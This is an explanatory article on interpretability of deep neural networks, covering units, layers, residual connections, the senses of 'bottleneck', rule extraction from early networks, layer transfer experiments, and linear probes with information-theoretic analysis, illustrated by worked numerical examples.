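# How deep networks are divided into layers, units and bottlenecks to explain what they represent

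## What a deep network is made of, and what explaining its representations means

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the name of an object or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers design the plan for these steps, called the architecture, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers used in them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. A trained network can therefore work well even though nothing in its code states the reasons for its outputs. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe what such a network does and why, in terms a person can follow. Processing one input takes billions of arithmetic steps, too many to explain one by one, so researchers group them into larger parts and ask what each part does or what information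 it carries.

### Units, layers and residual connections

The unit, or neuron, is the smallest of the usual parts. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the products to get a weighted sum. It then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice in image networks is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

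Take a unit with the weights 0.5, −1 and 2. On the inputs 3, 1 and 2 its weighted sum is 1.5 − 1 + 4 = 4.5, and it outputs 4.5. On the inputs 1, 4 and 0 the sum is −3.5, and it outputs 0. The three weights are parameters: training fixed them, and the network uses the same ones on every input. The outputs 4.5 and 0 are activations, numbers that the network computes for one particular input. (Most units also add a constant, itself a parameter, which the sums here leave out.)

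Without the nonlinearity, depth would add nothing to what a network can compute. If one layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₁, and the next multiplies the result by W₂, the output is W₂W₁x, which a single layer with weights W₂W₁ would also produce. With a nonlinearity σ between them, the output is W₂σ(W₁x), which in general no single table of weights can reproduce.

A layer is a group of operations that takes one set of activations and produces the next. In an image network the activations usually form a grid of positions, with several numbers at each position. A convolutional layer moves a small filter over this grid and computes a weighted sum at every position, using the same weights each time. The results from one filter make up a channel, which works like a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture. A colour photograph enters with three channels, for red,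 green and blue, and later layers can have hundreds or thousands. Since one set of weights produces a whole channel, researchers commonly count the channel as one unit.

Many networks also contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced their version because their plain networks did worse when they added more layers. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the first guess of an 18-layer plain network was wrong 27.94% of the time and that of a 34-layer one 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on the images it had trained on, so overfitting could not be the cause. He and colleagues then had each short stack of layers compute only a change F(x) and added the input back, giving y = F(x) + x. If a stack isn't useful, training can push F towards zero so that the stack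 passes its input along. With these links, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's barely changed, at 27.88%. Most of the links have no parameters of their own, but they affect interpretation because a residual block's output combines the information it received with what it computed.

### Processing and representation

ResNets, the networks built by He and colleagues, became the standard example of what there is to explain. *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of interpretability methods by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), puts a ResNet at about 5×10⁷ learned parameters and about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one image. The operation count is a round figure; He and colleagues counted 7.6 billion multiply-adds (each one multiplication and one addition) for their 101-layer network and 11.3 billion for the 152-layer one.

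Gilpin and colleagues' survey distinguished between explaining a deep network's processing and explaining its representations. Explaining the processing means showing why a particular input led to a particular output. Gilpin and colleagues compared this to explaining a program's execution trace, the record of the steps the program took on one run. Explaining the representations means describing what information the network contains, which they compared to explaining a program's internal data structures. In a payroll program, the trace would list the sums behind one employee's pay. A description of the data structures would identify the third column as hours worked, which is true for every employee but does not by itself explain anyone's pay.

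Explaining a network's processing means simplifying the 10¹⁰ operations involved. One method in the survey, LIME, runs the network on many altered versions of a single input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, which approximates the network near that input. Another covers each part of an image in turn and maps where this changes the output. Researchers can use either method without naming anything inside the network.

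To explain representations, the survey by Gilpin and colleagues relied on the way a network already groups its operations. A ResNet arranges its billions of operations into about 100 layers, and each layer computes between 64 and 2048 channels of information per pixel. ("Pixel" here must mean a position on the layer's own grid, which shrinks from 56×56 positions in an early stage to 7×7 in the last.) Gilpin and colleagues described the data between layers as flowing through "bottlenecks", since later layers receive the input only through them. In this usage, a representation is the set of activations at a bottleneck, treated as carrying information about the input.

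The survey sorted the work on representations by grain:

- By layer: the researcher takes everything that leaves a layer together and asks, for instance, whether a simple classifier can use it for a task that the network never trained on.
- By unit: the researcher takes single neurons or channels and asks what each responds to.
- By vector: the researcher takes other directions, meaning weighted combinations of units, and treats each combination as one quantity.

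A unit is a direction with weight 1 on one channel and 0 on all the rest. Stripes might instead correspond to a direction with weight 0.6 on one channel and 0.8 on another, in which case neither channel alone would be a good stripe detector. Researchers usually call what they hope to find along a direction a feature. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines a feature as a property of the input, such as "this part of the image contains a curve", and concedes that the idea is fuzzy. In practice, the word covers properties that the network does represent, not those it merely could.

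These choices differ a good deal in how much searching they require. A later survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that a researcher can test every neuron in a layer individually, but that n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups, or roughly 10⁷⁷ for 256 channels. Weighted combinations of neurons, or directions, are unlimited in number, and to find the interesting ones a researcher has to add something to the network, such as a trained classifier. Part of what the researcher finds may therefore come from the classifier or other added tool rather than from the network.

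### Ablation

Finding information in part of a network does not show that the network uses it. The usual test is ablation, which means removing the part or replacing its value and seeing how the output changes. Nanda describes a procedure that works for any activation: run the network until it has computed the activation, edit the value, and continue the run with the edited value. Setting a neuron to zero in this way prevents every later layer from using its output.

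Mueller and colleagues wrote the size of the effect as a difference:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z the part under test, z₁ its natural value on x, z₂ the replacement value, and m a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. The "do" marks a value that the researcher has forced. IE stands for indirect effect, the part of the input's influence that passes through z.

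The replacement z₂ can be zero, the part's average value over many inputs, or its value on another input, and the choice affects the result. The unit in the example above gave 4.5 on one input and 0 on another. Setting it to zero changes only the first run, while setting it to the average, 2.25, changes both. Two researchers who chose different replacements could therefore disagree about whether the unit matters on the second input, even if both ran their experiments correctly.

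### One block worked by hand

The 50-, 101- and 152-layer ResNets of Kaiming He and colleagues all have an early stage that works on a grid of 56×56 = 3,136 positions. Each block after the first in that stage receives 256 channels, reduces them to 64, computes on the 64, and expands the result to 256 again. A 1×1 filter combines the channels at one position only, while a 3×3 filter also includes the eight neighbouring positions, so for the same number of input channels, each of its weighted sums has nine times as many terms.

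| Layer in the block | Channels in and out | Multiply-adds per position | Multiply-adds over the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 filters | 256 to 64 | 256 × 64 = 16,384 | 51,380,224 |
| 3×3 filters | 64 to 64 | 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 | 115,605,504 |
| 1×1 filters | 64 to 256 | 64 × 256 = 16,384 | 51,380,224 |
| Whole block | 256 to 256 | 69,632 | 218,365,952 |

The block thus needs about 218 million multiply-adds, not counting the nonlinearities, some rescaling steps and the final addition of the input. It has only 69,632 weights because it applies the same weights at all 3,136 positions. Its output has 3,136 × 256 = 802,816 numbers.

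The narrow middle reduces computation. The block in the 34-layer network, which has two 3×3 layers on 64 channels, needs 73,728 multiply-adds per position, slightly more than this bottleneck block, but carries only a quarter as many channels from block to block. Two 3×3 layers on the full 256 channels would need about 1.18 million, some 17 times as many as the bottleneck block.

Grouping makes the network easier to explain in two steps. The first is to look only at the block's output and ignore how it was computed, which replaces 218 million multiply-adds with 802,816 numbers, a reduction by a factor of 272. That is still too many to inspect by hand. The second is to treat each channel as one thing, wherever on the grid it is active, which leaves 256 things, few enough for a person to look at. This second step gives the larger reduction, a factor of 3,136, but it assumes that a channel means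 the same thing at every position. Shared weights make this assumption plausible but do not guarantee that it holds.

Describing a block by its output channels leaves out much of what it computes. Suppose we know that one of the 256 output channels responds to fur. From that alone, we can't tell which input channels the block used or what the 64 channels in the middle contributed. We also can't tell whether this block detected the fur, because the residual connection adds the block's input to the result of its layers, channel by channel. The response may have come from an earlier block and passed through almost unchanged. To find out, we have to compare the channel before and after the block, or ablate what the block adds. An explanation in terms of channels is easier to follow than the full list of operations but less complete, a trade-off that Gilpin and colleagues considered central to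 the field.

### Five meanings of "bottleneck"

The word turns up throughout this literature in at least five senses.

- In Gilpin and colleagues' survey, a bottleneck is the data passing from one layer to the next, however wide.
- In a ResNet block, it is the narrow middle, here 64 channels between two sets of 256.
- A bottleneck activation, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues used the term in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), is an activation vector with far fewer dimensions than the parts that write to it and read from it.
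- The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in *The information bottleneck method* (1999), is a short code for one signal that keeps as much information as possible about another.
- A concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), is a network built so that its prediction has to pass through concepts that people have named.

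The survey's use of "bottleneck" is the one most likely to mislead. It means a cut, a set of activations that every path from input to output must pass through, however large that set is. The output of the block above qualifies even though it contains 802,816 numbers, more than five times the 150,528 in the input photograph (224×224 pixels in three colours). The 64 channels in the middle of the block are narrow but do not form a cut, because the residual connection runs around them.

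A concept bottleneck model has a narrow cut. Koh and colleagues shrank one layer of an ordinary image network to one unit per concept and trained each unit to predict its concept. They used 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, for grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for telling apart 200 species of bird. When they trained concepts and task together, the model did slightly better than a standard network on the X-rays (an error of 0.418 against 0.441 on the severity scale) and somewhat worse on the birds (19.9% wrong against 17.5%). Reading the same concepts out of the standard networks with linear combinations of units worked less well: 9.3% of the bird attributes came out wrong, against roughly 3% in the bottleneck models, so training on the task alone had not organised the network's information by these attributes.

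Even in the purpose-built models, a unit named for a concept can encode more than that concept. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observed that training requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. A unit for bone spurs could output 0.71 for one patient and 0.74 for another, both meaning "probably", and the difference might encode something unrelated that later layers use. A doctor who overwrites the unit's value would then also change that unrelated information. In information-theoretic terms, the unit is sufficient for its concept but not minimal. Almudévar and colleagues add a training penalty that makes each unit predictable from its concept alone, which turns the layer into an information bottleneck as well.

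## From reading every weight to testing whole layers, 1986 to 2014

### Networks small enough to read

Early networks had so few parameters that researchers could explain them weight by weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, presented back-propagation, which is still the standard way to train a deep network. It works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how a change in each weight would affect that error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. The units between input and output, called hidden units, have no target values, so training determines what they represent. Rumelhart and colleagues printed the weights and studied them to find out what the hidden units had come to represent.

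One of their networks detects mirror symmetry. It receives a row of six digits, each 0 or 1, and its output unit should come on only if the row reads the same from both ends. Between input and output sit two hidden units, each of which gives a value near 1 when its sum is well above zero and near 0 when it is well below. Counting the biases (the constants added to the sums), the whole network has 17 parameters. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, the weights from the six inputs to one hidden unit were:

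14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

The other hidden unit had the same weights with opposite signs, apart from rounding.

For the input 101101, the sum at the first hidden unit is 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, and the sum at the second is also 0. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on. Changing the last digit to 0 raises the first unit's sum to 14.2, so that unit comes on and switches the output unit off. When an asymmetrical input makes the first unit's sum negative, the second hidden unit comes on instead.

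The sizes of the weights matter as well. They stand in a ratio of almost exactly 1:2:4, which gives each pattern in the first three digits its own contribution to the sum:

| First three digits | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0 | 7.2 | −3.6 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 |

The sum returns to zero only when the last three digits mirror the first three. If the three weights had all been 5, the patterns 100 and 010 would both have contributed 5, and the network would have accepted 100010 as symmetrical.

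This explanation accounts for all 64 inputs and is still easy to follow, a combination that Gilpin and colleagues considered difficult to achieve. It also held in another run on the same problem, reported in a longer book chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). The individual weights came out differently, but the opposite signs and the 1:2:4 ratio returned. The explanation therefore depended on a relation among the weights, since no single weight meant much alone.

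Other small networks learned less tidy codes. For the same chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to copy eight input patterns to eight outputs through three hidden units. Three on/off units have eight states, so a binary code would have been enough. The network learned a different code, in which four of the eight patterns put one unit at half strength. Rounding the halves up would turn both (0.5, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0.5) into (1, 0, 1), and rounding them down would turn both (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) into (0, 0, 0), so either way the code would no longer distinguish all eight patterns.

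Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a larger network, with 576 weights not counting biases, on the relationships in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. They displayed only the 144 weights from the 24 people to a group of six hidden units, rather than going through every weight as they had before. They described what three of those units encoded: a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family. To make the weights easier to interpret, they had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that only the useful ones stayed large. The network had trained on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and got the other four right, which suggests that the hidden units had captured the structure of the families, though four cases are a small sample.

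### Turning each neuron into a rule

Studying weights by eye takes ingenuity and does not scale, so around 1990 several researchers tried to automate it by rewriting each neuron as an if-then rule. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, presented the KT algorithm and tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. KT goes through the network one layer at a time, finds a threshold for each neuron and writes a rule for when the neuron exceeds it. A merging step then restates the rules in terms of the network's inputs, which removes references to the neurons in between.

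Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, described such a search, which assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off, so each link carries its whole weight or nothing. The search looks for sets of inputs that guarantee a sum above the threshold, whatever the values of the other inputs.

Suppose a unit A has three inputs B, C and D with a weight of 1 each, a fourth input E with a weight of −1, and a threshold of 1.5. No single input can turn A on. B and C together give 2, which is enough as long as E is off. Trying larger and larger sets, and dropping any rule that a shorter one already covers, leaves four:

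- If B and C and not E, then A.
- If B and D and not E, then A.
- If C and D and not E, then A.
- If B and C and D, then A.

Merging multiplies the number of rules. If a unit in the next layer needs three units like A to be on, and each of those three has four rules, its condition can be stated in terms of the inputs in up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. Each further layer can multiply the number again.

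Searching for the rules within one unit also takes a lot of computation. A rule can require an input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, which makes 3ᵏ possible rules for k inputs. Fu reduced this number by noting that an input with a positive weight can help turn the unit on only when the input is on, and one with a negative weight only when it is off. That leaves 2ᵏ possible rules, or 1,024 for ten inputs and about a million for twenty. A better search can skip many of these, but a unit with twenty equal positive weights that turns on when any ten inputs are on still needs 184,756 rules, one for each way of choosing ten inputs from twenty.

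Towell and Shavlik's remedy was a more compact kind of rule, of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". Their method groups links with similar weights, gives every link in a group the group's average weight, discards groups that make no difference, readjusts the biases and then writes the rules. The four rules for A become "at least three of B, C, D and not-E", and the rule for the twenty-input unit becomes "at least ten of these twenty". On two problems from molecular biology, the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks. Their version of the older search produced about 300 rules per problem. However, *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* points out that the number of compact rules a unit might compute still grows exponentially with its inputs, so a method has to rely on the weights falling into convenient groups.

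Towell and Shavlik built their networks from rules written by people, so each unit had a name before training began. They assumed that training would not change a unit's meaning much. Most networks do not start with named units, and Towell and Shavlik called extracting rules from such networks extremely difficult.

AlexNet, the eight-layer image network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet competition in 2012, was far larger than earlier networks. Seminar slides by Izadinia (2014) show a closely related network by Zeiler and Fergus, in which one layer of 4,096 units feeds another of the same size. There are about 16.8 million weights between those two layers alone, and each unit in the second has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible sets of incoming links, a number with 1,234 digits.

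Gilpin and colleagues mention a related method, by Tsukimoto, whose computation grows only polynomially. A faster search would not have been enough, though, because networks like AlexNet also break the assumptions behind the rules. Their ReLU units can output any positive number, so describing them as "on" or "off" loses much of the information, as rounding did in the copying network. Their inputs are pixel brightnesses, and a rule about thousands of pixels would explain little even if it were correct. Towell and Shavlik had also warned that many small weights, each too weak to appear in a rule, can together change what a unit does. A unit with 4,096 inputs can have many such weights.

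### Reusing one layer on other tasks

Researchers shifted to whole layers more for engineering reasons than to explain what networks represent. In computer vision, they wanted to know whether a network trained on ImageNet could save them from training a new one for every task. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) used OverFeat, a public network similar to AlexNet that others had trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. They ran new images through it without changing its weights, and used the 4,096 activations at its first fully connected layer as a description of each image. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that compares weighted sums of those numbers, then classified the images.

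| Task | Measure | Best earlier method without a deep network | One layer and an SVM | The same with extra processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kinds of object | mean average precision | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | accuracy | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 species of bird | accuracy | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | accuracy | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| 64 attributes of objects, such as "furry" | area under the curve | 73.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
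| 9 attributes of people, such as "has glasses" | mean average precision | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |

The extra processing consisted of using sixteen cropped, rotated and mirrored versions of each image and simply rescaling the activations. Without it, the layer lost to the best earlier methods on scenes, birds and flowers. Gilpin and colleagues later wrote that this approach beat the state of the art in each case, which overstates the results of the plain version. They also listed object localisation among the tasks, but Razavian and colleagues only quoted another group's results for it. Still, a few thousand numbers computed for one purpose came close to systems that specialists designed for other purposes, some of which used extra annotations of body parts or flower outlines.

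Finding the same building or object in another photograph was harder. Razavian and colleagues compared photographs using only the distance between their sets of 4,096 activations. On photographs of Oxford buildings, which look much alike, this scored 32.2, against 81.7 for the best specialised method in their comparison. Searching over parts of each image and processing the activations further raised the score to 68.0. With the same additions, or with cropped and rotated copies in place of the search, the layer scored higher than the specialised methods on three of the other four collections and lower on the fourth, which showed sculptures.

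Razavian and colleagues also trained a separate SVM on the output of each layer for the 20-object task. Scores rose with depth until the last two fully connected layers, apart from small dips after each ReLU, which discards negative values. Researchers later developed this comparison into the probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a representation.

### Cutting a network at every layer

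A good score on a new task shows that a layer is useful, but not how far its features depend on the original task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured this layer by layer. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two sets of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network of AlexNet's design on each set. They then copied the first n layers of one network into a new one, gave the remaining layers fresh random weights and trained the result on B. They did this for every n from 1 to 7, in four versions:

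| Name | Copied layers come from | Copied layers during the new training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BnB | the network trained on B | frozen (fixed) | does cutting the network do harm by itself? |
| AnB | the network trained on A | frozen | do features learned on A serve for B? |
| BnB⁺ | the network trained on B | fine-tuned (free to change) | control for the extra training |
| AnB⁺ | the network trained on A | fine-tuned | does a start on A help with B? |

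In the name A3B, for example, the 3 means that the first three layers came from the network trained on A. If A3B did as well as a network trained on B throughout, the features of layer 3 would be general, at least as far as B was concerned. The uncut network for B classified 62.5% of test images correctly. Yosinski and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the others against this baseline:

| Cut after layer | BnB, frozen | AnB, frozen | Main cause of the loss in AnB |
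|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same as baseline | almost no loss | none to speak of |
| 2 | same as baseline | almost no loss | none to speak of |
| 3 | below baseline | slight loss | the cut itself |
| 4 and 5 | furthest below baseline | larger loss | the cut itself |
| 6 | nearly back to baseline | larger loss | features specific to A |
| 7 | nearly back to baseline | loss of about 8 points | features specific to A |

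The BnB column serves as a control for the others. Most of the loss at layer 4 also appeared there, when the lower layers came from a network trained on B itself. Without this control, the whole loss would look like evidence that layer 4 had specialised in the categories of A.

Fine-tuning removed the loss in BnB⁺ and raised the accuracy of AnB⁺ above the baseline, by an average of 1.6 points over all seven cuts and 2.1 points over those where at least five layers came from A. BnB⁺ had trained for just as long without such a gain, so the advantage came from training on other images.

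Frozen layers also transfer better between similar tasks. When Yosinski and colleagues divided the categories into man-made and natural things, the drop in accuracy at the last cut grew from 8 points to 25. Layers with random, untrained weights did far worse. Accuracy fell quickly over the first two layers and was close to chance from the third on, though other training settings might have improved it. Training had therefore taught the layers something useful even for a distant task. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) later used the experiment to check a different measure of generality, which compares layers' activations statistically.

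Engineers still reuse layers in both ways. When they have few labelled examples, they often freeze a pretrained network and train only a small model on its output, because adjusting millions of parameters would risk overfitting. When they have more data, they fine-tune the copied layers too.

### Why the loss in the middle matters

The four frozen layers in B4B came from a network that scored 62.5% on the same task, so their output contains enough information for that score. Yet training new layers 5 to 8, of the same size and on the same images, produced weights that worked less well than the originals. Yosinski and colleagues attributed the loss in BnB to co-adaptation between units on neighbouring layers. Training had fitted these units to each other while both layers were changing, and the upper layers could not relearn that fit with the lower ones fixed. The loss faded near the top of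 the network, probably because only one or two layers had to be relearned.

Co-adaptation counts against treating neighbouring layers as independent parts. A camera with a standard lens mount accepts a replacement lens because both are built to the same specification. The boundary between layers 4 and 5 did not work this way. New upper layers did not learn to use layer 4's output as well as the original ones had, because part of its usefulness depended on its fit with those particular layers. A description of layer 4 alone can list the information it passes on but miss this dependence.

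The result shows only what training could find. Other upper layers might have worked, and a different training method might have found them. The network also predated residual connections. Researchers have since tested the independence of layers more directly by deleting and reordering them in trained networks.

The linear SVMs of Razavian and colleagues do not get stuck in the same way, because their training problem has no poor local solutions. However, they can only use information that a weighted sum can pick out. A layer may therefore contain everything a task requires, in a form that the layers above it can use, and still score badly.

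## Why a layer boundary is called a bottleneck, and what probes of it show, 2015 to 2019

A layer can hold information that a linear classifier fails to pick out, so a claim about what the layer contains needs a definition of "contains" that doesn't depend on the classifier. Information theory provides that definition, and also a reason why even a wide layer boundary can reasonably be called a "bottleneck".

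### What no later layer can recover

In a plain chain of layers, with no connections that skip a layer, each layer receives only the activations of the layer before it. The output therefore depends on the input only through the activations at each boundary. If two photographs produce identical activations at layer 5, later layers cannot recover any difference between them, and the network produces the same output for both.

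In information theory, the entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. The mutual information I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) measures how much an input X and a layer's activations T reveal about each other. If a network always produces the same activations for the same input, then H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T). The data processing inequality states that if X determines Y, and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). This means that no layer can add information about the input, which is the starting point of *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016).

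The rule applies, for example, to a network whose input is two binary digits, p and q, and whose one hidden layer has two ReLU units, h₁ = ReLU(p + q) and h₂ = ReLU(p + q − 1).

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Do the digits differ? | First digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | no | 1 |

If the four inputs are equally likely, they carry 2 bits. The layer maps 01 and 10 to the same vector, (1, 0), which therefore occurs half the time, while the other two vectors occur a quarter of the time each. The entropy of the layer is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, so half a bit is lost. This doesn't matter if the network has to output whether the digits differ, because 01 and 10 have the same answer. But if it has to output the first digit, it can't be right more than three times out of four, however many layers follow, because (1,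 0) could have come from either input.

The main argument for explaining a network layer by layer is that a complete account of the activations at a cut covers everything about the input that can still affect the output. An account of a single unit may miss some of this information, because other units may carry it.

### Where to cut when links skip layers

In networks that are not plain chains, the argument holds only for a cut that no connection bypasses. In a residual block, the cut has to come after the addition, because the residual connection carries the input around the block's other layers. The block therefore loses no information even if those layers output zero for every input.

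Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network to classify handwritten digits, with 128 layers of 128 units each and a long link that carried the input past the first half. No layer in that half is a cut by itself, because a valid cut must also include what the link carries. The link made the network trainable, but only because the second half learned to work without the first. The weights in the first half were not zero, but classifiers trained on its layers found no useful signal. The falling training error did not reveal this.

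A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position. A cut has to include the vectors at all positions, because attention heads move information from some positions to others. The vector at position 7 alone is not a cut, because the next layer can also use information from position 3. For a passage of 100 tokens with 1,000 numbers at each position, the cut contains 100,000 numbers. Whether a vector is a cut does not depend on whether it is narrower than its neighbours, as the bottleneck activations of Elhage and colleagues are.

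### How wide the cuts are

The cuts in a 50-layer ResNet, worked out from the layer sizes that He and colleagues list, do not shrink steadily:

| Place in the network | Grid and channels | Numbers | Size relative to the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 1 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 | 5.33 |
| After pooling | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 | 1.33 |
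| End of stage 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 5.33 |
| End of stage 2 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 2.67 |
| End of stage 3 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | 1.33 |
| End of stage 4 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 0.67 |
| Average over the grid | 1 × 1 × 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.01 |

The number of values at a layer boundary is a poor guide to how much information they hold about the input. Pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, leaves 200,704 numbers. The network computes the 802,816 numbers at the end of stage 1 entirely from these, so by the data processing inequality the larger set holds no more information about the input than the smaller one.

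The sizes of the layers don't force a ResNet to discard much information either. A photograph with 8 bits per colour value takes up 1,204,224 bits. At 32 bits per activation, the end of stage 4 can hold about 3.2 million, enough for any such photograph. Only the final average, with 65,536 bits, is too small for that, but it still has far more than the roughly 20 bits needed to tell apart the 1.28 million training photographs. If a ResNet discards information before that average, it does so because of what its layers compute, and a researcher cannot tell from the architecture what is lost.

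### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio's probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer. It computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the probe's own parameters, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. As with the SVMs of Razavian and colleagues, its training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, so differences between layers don't come from unlucky training runs. Researchers later read layers without training anything by applying the network's own final step to their activations, a method called the logit lens.

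Alain and Bengio placed probes at the cuts in a trained 50-layer ResNet, one after the addition in each of the 16 residual blocks. Each probe sorted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

| Where the probe reads | Channels | Error after the first block of the stage | Error after the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 3 | 0.99 | – |
| Stage 1 (3 blocks) | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Stage 2 (4 blocks) | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
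| Stage 3 (6 blocks) | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Stage 4 (3 blocks) | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The error falls almost without interruption. Part of this drop could be an effect of the method, because Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over its grid to keep the probes small, which gave deeper probes more numbers. (If they treated the photograph the same way, its probe received only three.) But the number of channels stays constant within a stage, and the error still drops from 0.77 to 0.51 in stage 3. Between the last block of stage 2 and the first of stage 3, the number of channels doubles and the error rises slightly. On a second network, Inception v3, they gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations, and the error again fell with depth. That comparison was also flawed, because 1,000 is a quarter of the activations at some points in the network and about 0.2% of the 426,320 at another.

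Probes can do better at each successive layer even though, by the data processing inequality, each layer has at most as much information as the one before. In the example with two digits, no weighted sum of p and q, compared with a threshold, can separate "the digits differ" from "the digits are equal" on all four inputs. The hidden layer loses half a bit of information, but a weighted sum of its units can separate the two cases, since h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they are equal.

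Alain and Bengio illustrated the same point by showing a picture of a lion both as an image and as the raw digits of the image file. The digits contain at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from them. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a simple classifier can extract an answer from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. If it measured the amount of information, the original image would always score at least as high as any layer.

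Probe scores can rise through the layers of an untrained network, so a rise alone does not prove that a layer has learned anything. In a small network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a later layer before training, when all the weights were random. Most of the drop came at the first ReLU. Because random layers can make classes easier to separate, probe scores on a trained network need to be compared with scores on an untrained one.

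### What the probe itself learns

A more powerful probe may learn the task itself, and researchers may then wrongly credit the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might always be tag 17. English grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only solve it by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

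| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless control task, so its high score is little evidence of what ELMo represents. When the task was to identify the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this size scored slightly higher on the control version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3). Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

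Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Most English words have a usual part of speech, so the probes may be more accurate there because they recognise words. Ranking layers by probe accuracy alone, as in the ResNet experiment, can't rule out explanations like this.

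Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise that a good probe should be weak. Write Y for the property and L for the probe's average loss in bits. The probe then guarantees that

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − L

and a better probe, having a smaller L, gives a tighter guarantee. In the example with two digits, a linear probe on the raw input cannot get its loss for "do the digits differ?" below 1 bit. Since H(Y) is also 1 bit, the guarantee is zero, although the digits settle the question completely. On this view a researcher should always use the strongest probe available.

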